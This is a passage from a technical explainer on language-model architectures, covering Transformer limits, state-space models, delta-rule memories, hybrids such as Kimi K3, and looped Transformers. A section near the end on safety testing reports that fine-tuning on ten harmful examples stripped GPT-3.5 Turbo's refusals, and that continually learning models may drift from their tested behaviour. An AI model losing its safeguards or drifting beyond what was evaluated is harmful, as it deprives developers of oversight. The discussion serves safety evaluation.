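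The proof shows what the longer chains can do by making the Transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The Transformer writes one step of text for each step of the machine. It cannot go back and change its text, so it has to reconstruct the tape's current state. It adds up all the past movements to find the machine's position, uses attention to find the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol written then.

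This proof uses a somewhat idealized Transformer. Its attention divides all the weight equally among the best-matching tokens, and each layer can normalise a chosen part of a token's vector. A polynomial number of steps could also be a million or a billion passes through a large model, which Merrill and Sabharwal concede is probably impractical. Still, the result means that the limit applies to what a Transformer can do before it writes, which is why some arguments for monitoring chains of thought rely on it.

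### What extra layers add

Layers are a more economical way to get sequential steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that a Transformer can follow the cups without writing anything if its depth grows with the logarithm of the list, much as in the method of merging swaps in pairs. For a list of n items, their construction needs this many layers:

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

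The brackets mean rounding up. A standard Transformer with 61 layers, the same number as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, could therefore handle about 16,000 swaps. The formula gives 64 swaps for 32 layers and about 262,000 for 80 layers. The paper's figures of 107 and 440,000 are higher because they leave out the rounding. Few practical tasks involve 16,000 dependent updates with no chance to write anything down, so for this problem the limit is much less severe than "cannot" suggests.

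The same paper gives a construction for checking whether a network of links connects two points. It first finds all connections of one link, then those of up to two, four, eight and so on. In theory, 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. However, for n points the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about two million for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so the model's memory would limit the size of the problem long before its number of layers did.

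Making the network wider is a poor substitute for making it deeper, because at a fixed depth the width would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the input length to get beyond TC⁰. Looping is another way to add depth, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped Transformer can match any deterministic chain of thought using one loop per step. But if another unproven assumption holds, depth that grows only logarithmically is not enough to solve systems of linear equations.

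Merrill and Sabharwal tested their prediction by training ordinary Transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects. For each network, they measured the longest stretch it could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that length took about 4.8 additional layers, close to the four in the formula. The fitted line gives about 23 rearrangements for 6 layers and about 310 for 24. Doubling the width of a 6-layer network added only about seven. These results come from the best of several training runs at each size, so a typical run may do worse.

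### Running memories with the same limit

A running memory looks like an obvious solution, since a thousand swaps would bring a thousand updates. In state-space models, the family of designs that includes Mamba, the basic update is:

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

Here h is the memory, x is the current token's vector, and A and B are tables of numbers. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that Mamba and an earlier model, S4, are nevertheless confined to TC⁰. In Mamba, A can only multiply each entry of the memory by its own factor, so it can make an entry fade but cannot move the contents of one entry into another. Factors can be multiplied in any order with the same result, just as flips can be counted in any order, so a circuit of fixed depth can compute the product. In S4, A is the same at every token, so the updates reduce to raising one table to a power, which is also in TC⁰.

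Older recurrent networks escape the limit because they apply a nonlinear function at every update, but this makes them hard to train in parallel. The other remedy is to let A depend on the token and mix the entries of the memory. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, show how small a change can be enough. In the running memory they use, called Gated DeltaNet, the key k of the current token determines the mixing. If k = (1, −1)/√2, the original and modified tables are:

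I − kkᵀ = [½ ½; ½ ½]  and  I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

I is the table that changes nothing, and a semicolon separates the rows. If the memory holds (7, 3), the first table turns it into (5, 5), and the original values are lost. The second swaps the values, giving (3, 7). According to Merrill and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi Linear all use the version without the factor of 2. So in theory, a hybrid model does not necessarily track state better than a Transformer.

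Training the modified version takes slightly more sequential steps than training attention, since the number grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but Merrill and colleagues argue that it is essentially as parallel in practice. If so, the Transformer is more limited in what it can compute than parallel training requires.

### What training finds

All these limits apply to a model that must answer exactly on every input, however long. They do not rule out a model that is right about most lists, or about every list of a practical length. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

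Trained networks often do worse than the theory allows. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal measured how many layers networks needed for 90% accuracy on sequences of increasing length. A one-layer recurrent network and a one-layer state-space model with a modified A solved the five-object problem at every length tested. As predicted, Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences. But they also needed more layers for longer sequences on an easier problem that TC⁰ circuits can solve. Either these networks cannot represent everything in TC⁰, or training fails to find a solution that exists.

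The factor of 2 made a large difference in practice. Merrill, Li and colleagues trained small networks on short programs that repeatedly swap the values of five variables. The modified running memory stayed nearly perfect at all lengths tested, while the Transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the programs grew. Without the factor of 2, a network that used only the running memory scored about 22% after 128 updates, hardly better than guessing among five values. Training was easier than it is for many real models because the programs included checks that revealed intermediate values.

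*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gave networks less help, showing them only the correct final order during training. The networks trained on lists of 2 to 10 swaps and were then tested on longer lists. A 7-layer Transformer got every list right at the training lengths, but only 28% at 11 to 19 swaps and none at 20 to 40. A wider, 12-layer Transformer also got none right at 20 to 40. A small looped Transformer got 91% at 11 to 19 swaps, but even the best looped models were close to guessing at 40 to 80.

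Lack of depth probably does not explain the 7-layer network's failure at 11 to 19 swaps, since 6-layer networks in the 2025 experiment handled about 23 items after training on much longer sequences. The 7-layer network more likely learned a method that worked only for short lists. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, Transformers learned to track state at a single length fairly efficiently but needed much more data to do it at several lengths, even when the training data included all of those lengths.

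Uncertainty makes state tracking harder for running memories too. If a model can't be sure whether each swap happened, it has to track probabilities. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) notes that a memory of four numbers is enough to track the order of five objects when every swap is certain, but a full record of the probabilities needs 120, one for each possible order.

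It is also unclear how much state tracking matters for ordinary language tasks. Merrill, Li and colleagues built a hybrid with 7 billion parameters that uses the modified memory, and compared it with Olmo 3, a similar Transformer. After the main stage of training, the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on code (17.1 against 19.6), where better state tracking should help most, and higher on multiple-choice science questions (67.4 against 64.0). After a further stage, it was slightly ahead on code (32.9 against 32.1), but its lead in science was still larger.

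## Replacing attention with a running memory

Developers build hybrids mainly to avoid the compute and storage that a growing key-value cache requires. Better state tracking is a minor reason. With a running memory, the millionth token takes no more compute or storage to produce than the thousandth. But because the memory has a fixed size, it cannot keep everything.

### From attention to a running sum

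Written out for a single token i, with query q, keys k and values v, the attention formula is:

oᵢ = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

The sums run over all tokens j up to i. Because the exponential combines the query with each key, the network has to go through all the keys again whenever the query changes. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with a dot product φ(q) · φ(k). The function φ makes every entry of a vector positive: it adds 1 to positive entries and turns a negative entry x into eˣ. The query can then move outside the sum:

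Σⱼ vⱼ (φ(kⱼ) · φ(qᵢ)) = (Σⱼ vⱼ φ(kⱼ)ᵀ) φ(qᵢ)

The part in brackets on the right is a table of numbers that does not depend on the query. The network can keep it as a running total S, along with a second total z for the division:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ
zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)
oᵢ = Sᵢ φ(qᵢ) / (zᵢ · φ(qᵢ))

The product vφ(k)ᵀ contains every entry of v multiplied by every entry of φ(k). Once the network has added this product to S, it can discard the key and the value. This method, called linear attention, gives different results from standard attention, because reproducing the exponential exactly would take a φ with infinitely many entries.

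Katharopoulos and colleagues tested the method on generating images and recognizing speech. They found that it performed about as well as ordinary attention and generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster. The method was less successful with language. According to Raschka, the early versions lowered accuracy, and he never saw one used in a leading open-weight model.

The memory saving depends on the length of the text. Raschka's formula gives the size of a layer's running memory as heads × head size × head size × bytes per number. The 80-layer model whose ordinary cache takes 336 GB at 128,000 tokens would need 2.1 MB per layer, or 168 MB in total, which is 1/2,000 of the cache. The running memory has a fixed size, equal to the cache for 64 tokens, so it saves nothing on a one-line question.

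### Mamba and controlled forgetting

A plain running sum never discards anything, so old entries pile up and blur the new ones. State-space models, which engineers first used to describe systems that change continuously over time, let old entries fade. In Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, each entry x of a token's vector has its own small memory h:

hᵢ = exp(ΔᵢA) hᵢ₋₁ + ΔᵢBᵢxᵢ
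yᵢ = Cᵢ · hᵢ

The numbers in A are learned and negative, so exp(ΔA) lies between 0 and 1 and sets the fraction of each memory entry that the network keeps. B controls where the new input goes in the memory, and C controls what the network reads out, so they work somewhat like a key and a query. The network computes Δ, B and C from each token, which is why Gu and Dao call the model selective.

For example, one entry of the memory might hold the value 5, with A = −1, B = 1 and x = 2. If Δ is 0.1, the network keeps 90% of the old value and adds 0.2, giving 4.7. If Δ is 3, it keeps only 5% and adds 6, giving 6.2. With a small Δ, a token such as "the" therefore barely changes the entry, while a large Δ replaces nearly all of the old value with new input.

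Mamba-2, the next version, uses one fraction α for a whole head. Its update is then the running sum of linear attention with a fade:

Sᵢ = αᵢSᵢ₋₁ + vᵢkᵢᵀ

Later designs generally drop the division by z and include φ in the calculation of keys and queries. *Mamba-3* (2026) makes three further changes. First, each write combines the current input with the previous one. Second, the factors in A become complex numbers, which rotate pairs of entries as well as shrinking them, and this helps with some of the state tracking that earlier versions could not do. The third change, which is optional, processes several inputs and outputs together, which improves the model but slows training.

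Mamba-2 can make room in a head's memory only by fading everything in it at once, so it can't replace a single outdated fact. For example, after reading that Mary has moved from Leeds to York, the network should replace her old city and leave the other facts unchanged.

### The delta rule as a step of training

The delta rule lets the network correct a single association. It first uses the current key to look up what the memory already holds, then compares the result with the new value and writes only the difference:

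Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + β(vᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁kᵢ)kᵢᵀ

This is one step of gradient descent, the method by which developers train neural networks. Suppose the aim is for S to return the value v when given the key k. Half the squared error of that recall is:

E(S) = ½‖Sk − v‖²

The gradient of E, which gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, is (Sk − v)kᵀ. A step of size β against it is:

S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

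This is exactly the delta rule. The network calculates β from the current token, usually between 0 and 1.

In this example, the memory starts empty, each key and value has two entries, and β = 1. The first token has the key (1, 0) and the value (4, 2), and the second has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (1, 3).

1. The memory is empty, so the first lookup returns (0, 0) and the error is the whole value. After the write, S = [4 0; 2 0].
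2. The second key overlaps with the first, so looking it up returns (2.4, 1.2), although the network has not stored anything under it yet.
3. The error is (1, 3) − (2.4, 1.2) = (−1.4, 1.8).
4. Multiplying the error by the second key gives the correction [−0.84 −1.12; 1.08 1.44].
5. The new memory is S = [3.16 −1.12; 3.08 1.44].

The table compares this with simply adding both associations.

| Lookup | Correct value | Simple addition | Delta rule |
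|---|---|---|---|
| First key | (4, 2) | (4.6, 3.8) | (3.16, 3.08) |
| Second key | (1, 3) | (3.4, 4.2) | (1, 3) |

The delta rule recalls the newest association perfectly but damages the older one. If the second key had been (0, 1), at right angles to the first, the memory would have recalled both correctly. At most two keys with two entries can be at right angles to each other, and at most 128 keys with 128 entries. Once a text needs more keys than that, some writes have to disturb older associations.

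Most current designs combine the delta rule with fading. *Stuck on "A"* (2026), an experiment that converted a small Qwen model into a hybrid, gives the update of Kimi Delta Attention, the version that the Chinese company Moonshot uses in its Kimi models:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ Diag(αᵢ)(I − βᵢkᵢkᵢᵀ) + βᵢvᵢkᵢᵀ

If every α is 1, this is the delta rule with the brackets multiplied out. Diag(α) lets each entry of the key fade at its own rate. Gated DeltaNet, the memory in Qwen3-Next, has one rate per head, so everything in a head fades equally fast. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that Kimi's version still has only a single β to control the strength of each correction. The update has an equivalent form that processes the text in parallel chunks, so training does not have to follow the tokens strictly one at a time.

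### The limit on copying

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that no model with a fixed-size memory can copy texts of unlimited length. Once the model has read a text, what it writes depends only on the state of its memory. If two different texts leave the memory in the same state, the model will write the same copy for both, and at least one copy will be wrong. The model can therefore copy at most one text correctly for each state.

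A memory of 20 bits has 1,048,576 possible states. There are 456,976 strings of four letters, so each can have its own state. There are 11,881,376 strings of five letters, so the model can copy at most 9% of them. For six letters, the limit is 0.3%. A bigger memory lets the model copy longer strings before it fails, but to avoid failure at any length, the memory has to grow in proportion to the text. The proof makes no assumption about how the network updates its memory, so it covers Mamba, the delta rule and anything more elaborate.

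A Transformer avoids the problem because its cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer Transformer that copies text by finding the last few tokens it has written in the original and writing whatever came next there. When they trained Transformers to copy, the networks appeared to use the same method. Accuracy held up when the text contained a repeated run of up to four tokens and fell when the run had five or more.

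Capacity doesn't explain all the failures of running memories. A memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers could in theory store about 2,000 tokens, yet trained models fail on much shorter texts. In models with about 160 million parameters, Mamba needed around 100 times as many examples as Transformers to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. When models were trained on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer, while a Transformer with a suitable encoding of position stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000.

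Jelassi and colleagues also gave existing language models a phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a Transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Both model families were trained on the same text, and the Mamba models were slightly better at predicting it overall. A model can therefore have a low average prediction error and still be poor at exact recall, since few words in ordinary text require it.

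The order of the information matters too. In another test, the model had to find what followed a given run of letters in a text. When the run came after the text, Mamba did badly on strings longer than those in training. When the run came before the text, Mamba did perfectly, because it could ignore everything until a match appeared. A running memory is well suited to tasks where the question comes before the text, but users often paste in a long document and ask about it afterwards.

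### How hybrids combine the two

Jelassi and colleagues concluded that researchers should add something like attention to models with running memories. They gave the example of a person translating a novel, who could never memorise the book but can look back at the page.

Nvidia's researchers tested the idea at a larger scale in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), with models of 8 billion parameters trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure Mamba models matched the Transformer on many tasks but fell behind on copying and on learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. The comparison is old but unusually informative, because the models were trained on the same data.

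Later hybrids have similar proportions, as the layer counts in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) show. The table leaves out feed-forward layers.

| Model | Running memory | Layers with running memory | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H 8B (Nvidia) | Mamba-2 | 24 | 4 |
| Nemotron-H 56B (Nvidia) | Mamba-2 | 54 | 10 |
| Qwen3-Next (Alibaba) | Gated DeltaNet | 36 | 12 |
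| Kimi Linear (Moonshot) | Kimi Delta Attention | 20 | 7 |

Kimi Linear has 48 billion parameters. Raschka says its cache is 75% smaller and it generates text up to six times faster. The first figure follows almost directly from the design, since 20 of its 27 layers have no cache. The other seven still do, so a hybrid's cache keeps growing with the text, but each additional token adds less to it. In the 80-layer example, replacing three quarters of the attention layers would shrink the cache from 336 GB to 84 GB.

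IBM's Granite 4.0, a family of open-weight models for businesses, consists mostly of Mamba-2 layers with occasional attention layers. Kate Soule of IBM says this design cuts memory use by up to 70%, enough to run some tasks on one processor instead of several. IBM also reports that a hybrid with 3 billion parameters outperforms its earlier Transformer with 8 billion. This comparison is weaker evidence than Nvidia's because the two models are from different generations and may differ in training as well as architecture.

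Granite has no position encoding, since a memory that processes tokens in order already reflects that order. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the strongest test of a hybrid so far, has none either. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes K3 as essentially Kimi Linear scaled up from 48 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion, which made it by far the largest open-weight model in July 2026. K3 accepts a million tokens and uses about 104 billion parameters per token, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*.

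K3 came close to the best models of its time. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that Artificial Analysis, a testing company, scored it 57 on its general index, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So a model can use a running memory in place of about three quarters of its attention layers and still be competitive. It is much harder to tell whether the running memory made K3 better. Moonshot, which publishes under the name Kimi, claims that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its training compute as the previous generation, but it credits that gain to all its changes together, including new connections between layers, sparser experts and better data.

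K3 also answered more factual questions correctly than its predecessor, 46% against 33%, but its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%. These questions test what a model learned in training more than what it can recall from a text, so differences in training are at least as likely to explain the rise as lossy memory is.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

At least one developer has moved away from hybrids. In June 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax released M1, a model of 456 billion parameters that used a form of linear attention called lightning attention. Its next model, M2, went back to ordinary attention in every layer. According to Raschka's summary of the company's reasons, linear attention had seemed to work on ordinary prompts but had poor accuracy in reasoning and in conversations of several turns. AI agents work under these conditions, so a developer who relied on short tests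 could miss the problem until late.

Lightning attention lacks the delta rule's correction step, so MiniMax's experience is stronger evidence against the older kind of memory than against all hybrids. The more recent K3 did well on the kind of work that MiniMax worried about. The Decoder reports that K3 was rated 1,668 on a test of agents doing professional tasks, above Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,600 but below Fable 5 at 1,760. That result would be hard to explain if hybrids were fundamentally weak at long, many-step tasks. But K3 is far larger than M2, which has 230 billion parameters, and its size could compensate for a weaker memory.

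### Automated search for better memories

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) sorts the many design options for a running memory by what the memory stores, how the network revises it and how the network retrieves information from it. Testing each candidate in a small model takes little compute, so designing these memories has become a popular problem for AI systems that do research.

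Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, built one such system, ASI-Arch. Language models proposed changes to DeltaNet (a network based on the delta rule), wrote the code, trained the result and analysed what happened. The search went through these stages:

1. The system ran 1,773 experiments on networks of 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet.
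2. Xu and colleagues picked about 150 of these and trained them at 340 million parameters, where 105 beat the existing designs.
3. They trained the best five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens.

The paper describes the 105 designs as state of the art, but the gains at the last stage were small. Across 14 tests, DeltaNet averaged 51.04 and the best new design averaged 52.01, a gain of 0.97 points. Mamba-2, which humans designed, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points, and one of the five finalists beat it by only 0.07. On the six tests not used in the search, the average gain was 0.29 points.

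The new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory at their peak. Since every finalist trained on the same number of tokens, some of the improvement may reflect the extra computation. The ranking is also questionable because Gated DeltaNet, the version that Alibaba adopted for Qwen3-Next, scored below plain DeltaNet, at 50.46. Averages at this scale may therefore not identify the designs worth scaling up.

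Few of the ideas were new. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify where each component came from. It traced 52% to the research literature, 38% to the system's earlier experiments and 10% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, the original share was 7%. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) also reports 1,773 rounds and 105 successful designs, so it probably describes the same search and should not count as independent confirmation.

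The later search by Liu and colleagues used 16 agents based on GPT-6 Astra, each given a background in a different discipline, and allowed them 80 attempts in total. The agents' best design adds a single vector to the usual table of the delta rule. The vector holds information relevant to every query, and the network updates it first, so the table only has to correct the remaining error. Liu and colleagues compared four designs at 1.3 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation for each, which removes one of the doubts about ASI-Arch. All scores are percentages.

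| Design | Common-sense questions | Finding planted facts | Retrieval from real documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 53.7 | 55.0 | 33.2 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 53.9 | 59.1 | 32.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 52.7 | 66.9 | 32.5 |
| The agents' design | 54.5 | 67.3 | 33.4 |

The agents' design scored highest in every column, but always by less than a point. Gated DeltaNet-2, an earlier design by people, beat Gated DeltaNet by 12 points at finding planted facts, the largest improvement in the table. That gain did not carry over to real documents, where all four designs scored within one point of each other. The comparison includes no Transformer, so it does not show how far these memories still are from full attention.

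### Memories that learn while in use

If the delta rule is a step of training, then a model that uses it already trains a very small network as it reads. That network is the table S, which turns keys into values. Several researchers have asked what happens when a more powerful network takes its place.

Sun, Li and colleagues called this test-time training in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024). Their memory is a table in one version and a two-layer network in another. For each stretch of text, the model updates its memory with a gradient step on the error of reconstructing one view of a token from another, then uses the updated memory to produce its output. With a table as memory and one step per token, this gives the delta rule. In their experiments, the model's predictions kept improving as the text got longer, as a Transformer's do, whereas Mamba's stopped improving after about 16,000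 tokens.

*Titans*, which Ali Behrouz and two colleagues at Google published at the end of 2024, also uses a network M as the memory. Its update has two parts:

Uᵢ = ηᵢUᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ∇E(Mᵢ₋₁)
Mᵢ = (1 − αᵢ)Mᵢ₋₁ + Uᵢ

E is again the error of recalling a value from its key. Behrouz and colleagues call its gradient "surprise" because it is large when the memory predicts the new token's value badly. The term with η carries part of the previous change forward, so a surprising token also affects how strongly the model records the tokens that follow it. If η is 0.9 and no later token is surprising, the change is still 35% of its original size ten tokens later. The factor 1 − α makes old contents fade. Titans combines this memory with ordinary attention over recent text, and Behrouz and colleagues tested it on texts of more than two million tokens.

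Behrouz and other colleagues generalised the idea in *Nested Learning* (2025), which treats a model as a set of learning problems nested inside one another, each updating at its own speed. In an ordinary Transformer, attention takes in every new token, while the weights never change after training. Their own model, Hope, adds blocks that update at different intervals between these extremes. One block might change every few tokens and hold the details of the current paragraph, while another changes after many thousands and retains what recurs. They reported that Hope predicted text better than Titans and ordinary Transformers of similar size.

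A more powerful memory may use its space better, but the limit on copying still applies. Titans' memory network, for example, has a fixed number of weights and therefore a finite number of states.

### The continual-learning argument

Nested Learning is partly a response to the complaint that language models stop learning once training ends. A person who starts a job gets better at it for months, while a model starts every conversation from the same point. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to a patient with amnesia who remembers the distant past and the present moment but forms no new long-term memories. If AI systems need to learn on the job to replace experienced workers, they will need some way to keep what they learn.

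Developers can already let a model save notes, search old conversations and use a very long context. These methods work for facts that can be put into words, but they seem less suited to skills that are hard to write down. Even a long context also fills up eventually. An agent that reads and writes 100,000 tokens a day would fill K3's one-million-token context in ten days.

The other option is to keep training the weights, but new training tends to damage old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The two-entry memory above is a small example, since writing the second association changed the recalled value of the first from (4, 2) to (3.16, 3.08). Supporters of a new architecture hope that memories that update at different speeds will reduce the damage, because fast blocks can store new material while slow ones preserve the old.

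The argument for a successor therefore depends on two claims. The first is that notes and long contexts are insufficient. The second is that changing the architecture would prevent forgetting better than changing the training, for example by mixing old examples in with new ones. The evidence for the second claim is still thin. The papers that introduced test-time training, Titans and Hope tested models of at most about 1.3 billion parameters, and better scores on long texts don't show that a model can accumulate skill over months. Kimi K3, which is about 2,000 times larger, shows that a memory based on the delta rule can work in a leading model, but it uses that memory to process the current text, not to store lasting experience.

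### Safety tests for a model that changes

Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before they release it. These tests are informative partly because users get the same weights the developer tested. That remains true with a running memory that starts afresh in each conversation, but such a memory can widen the gap between the input lengths a model accepts and the lengths it has been tested on. IBM trained Granite 4.0 on sequences of over half a million tokens and validated it up to 128,000, while Soule says the architecture itself sets no hard limit.

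If a model keeps what it learns, it can come to behave differently than it did in testing. Two copies of the same release would behave differently after a month with different users. A user could also teach a model something harmful in small steps, none of which looks alarming by itself. Investigators of an incident would need the state of the memory at that moment as well as the original weights, so the developer would have to save copies regularly. The developer could also use these copies to return a model to an earlier state. Removing one harmful lesson would be harder, because a running memory mixes everything it stores in the same numbers, whereas a key-value cache has separate entries for each stretch of text.

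Researchers have measured this kind of change in models that customers retrain on purpose. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and removed most of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Training on ordinary, harmless instructions also weakened its refusals, but less. The second result matters more for continual learning because it suggests a model could become less safe without anyone intending it.

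These experiments changed the weights in short bursts of training, so they do not show how quickly a model like Hope would drift in everyday use. *Titans* and *Nested Learning* measure how well their models predict text, recall facts and reason, but not whether the models still refuse harmful requests after long use. A developer could test this by running the release tests, letting copies of the model learn from different users for several weeks, and then repeating the tests on each copy.

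## Reusing layers and reasoning without words

A running memory changes how much a model can keep from earlier tokens, but every new token still passes through a fixed number of layers. A looped Transformer removes that limit by sending a token's vector through some of its layers more than once. This lets it take more steps in sequence, which some problems require, without storing more weights.

### From one repeated block to 132 layers

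The idea of reusing layers is almost as old as the Transformer. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) replaced the stack of different layers with a single block applied repeatedly. Two of the Transformer's eight inventors, Jakob Uszkoreit and Lukasz Kaiser, co-wrote the paper. In one version, the network also calculated after each pass whether each token needed more processing. When a token halted, its vector stayed fixed while the network kept updating the others.

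On bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question about short stories, an ordinary Transformer trained on all 20 got 22.1% of answers wrong, compared with 0.47% for the Universal Transformer and 0.29% for the version with halting. That version averaged 2.3 passes per token when the answer depended on one fact from the story, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. But halting made translation slightly worse, and *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) reports that later versions have tended to drop it.

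Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, brought the idea to a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. They kept separate layers for the beginning and end and looped only the middle:

1. Two entry layers convert the tokens into vectors, e.
2. The network fills a starting state, s₀, with random numbers.
3. A core of four layers combines e with the current state to produce the next one: sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁). The network repeats this r times.
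4. Two exit layers convert the last state into probabilities for the next token.

A token therefore passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers. With r = 32, that makes 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight.

The core receives e in every loop so that the state stays tied to the text. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which uses the data at every step. Starting from a random state makes the core more likely to reach the same result from any starting point. They also drew r at random during training, with an average of 32, so that the finished model would work with different numbers of loops.

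Their first two attempts failed. In one, repeated mixing made the vectors of all the tokens in a text nearly identical. In the other, the network learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. A third run, with different normalisation and a lower learning rate, trained smoothly on 800 billion tokens. The table shows how its scores depend on the number of loops. Guessing would give 25% in both columns.

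| Loops | Layers run | Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | Academic knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 34.9% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 20 | 57.2% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 36 | 66.1% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68 | 68.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 132 | 69.9% | 31.4% |

On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model solved none of the problems with one loop and up to 42% with 32. The extra loops require much more computation. The core holds about 1.5 billion weights and the entry and exit layers another 1.5 billion, so 32 loops take as much computation per token as an ordinary Transformer with 1.5 + 32 × 1.5 = 49.5 billion weights. OLMo 2, an ordinary Transformer with 7 billion weights, scored 66% on the same test, though it had trained on five times as many tokens.

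The model benefits from more loops when it has more to work out. On a harder set of science questions, it stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops with no examples in the prompt. With one example it improved until about 20 loops, and with 25 to 50 examples until about 32.

### Deciding when to stop

Running 32 loops for every token is wasteful if most tokens are easy. Geiping and colleagues used a simple stopping rule that required no extra training. After each loop, the software compares the new next-token probabilities p with the previous ones q:

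KL(p, q) = Σ p ln(p / q)

The network stops when the result falls below 0.0005. Suppose only two tokens are possible and p is (0.6, 0.4). If q was (0.55, 0.45), the result is 0.0051 and the network continues. If q was (0.59, 0.41), the result is 0.0002 and it stops. The model ran about 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. Its score on a conversation test fell only from 5.63 to 5.56.

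A network can also learn when to stop. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance and several universities that does this. After each loop, a small component called the exit gate calculates the probability of stopping there, given that the network has not stopped earlier. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 for the first three loops, the chance of having stopped is 0.2 after one loop, 0.6 after two and 0.84 after three. The user sets a threshold, and the model stops after the first loop where this cumulative chance reaches it, so a threshold of 0.8 gives three loops and 0.5 gives two.

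Such a gate is hard to train because later loops usually predict better. The gate shifts towards them, so they receive more training and improve further, until the gate always selects the last loop. Zhu and colleagues counteracted this by rewarding the gate for spreading its selections across the loops. They then trained it separately to continue only when another loop had improved the prediction. On MMLU, the model scored 66% with this gate, using an average of 2.5 loops, and 67% with all four loops.

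A model that learns when to stop looping can still fail on problems harder than those it was trained on. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tested whether a Universal Transformer could tell if one point in a network was reachable from another. The model barely increased its number of loops as routes got longer, and it did no better than chance on routes of eight or more links.

### What Ouro gained, and where the gains stopped

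Ouro comes in two sizes, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and was trained on up to 7.7 trillion tokens. The whole stack, 24 layers in the smaller model and 48 in the larger, runs four times. It has no separate entry and exit layers like those Geiping and colleagues used.

The larger model scored 90.9% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 62.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has three times as many parameters. On MMLU, which depends more on stored facts, it scored 74.6%, slightly below Qwen3-8B's 76.6%. The two families trained on different data, so the architecture may not account for the whole gap in mathematics. After both were trained in written reasoning, Qwen3-8B led by 66.7% to 50.3% on AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition.

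Ouro saves memory for weights but not computation. Four passes through 2.6 billion weights take about as much computation as one pass through 10.4 billion, which is more than Qwen3-8B needs. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) similarly estimates that Ouro-2.6B uses 2.63 times as much computation per token as Qwen3-4B.

The model performed worse when it ran more loops than it had in training, especially on long problems. The table gives results for the larger model, with MMLU scores from the base version and olympiad scores from the version trained in written reasoning.

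| Loops | MMLU | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 67.6% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| 4 (as trained) | 74.6% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 74.4% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 73.8% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 72.2% | 39.3% |

So a developer cannot train a model with four loops and assume that eight will solve harder problems. Zhu and colleagues began training with eight loops but switched to four because of sudden jumps in the training error.

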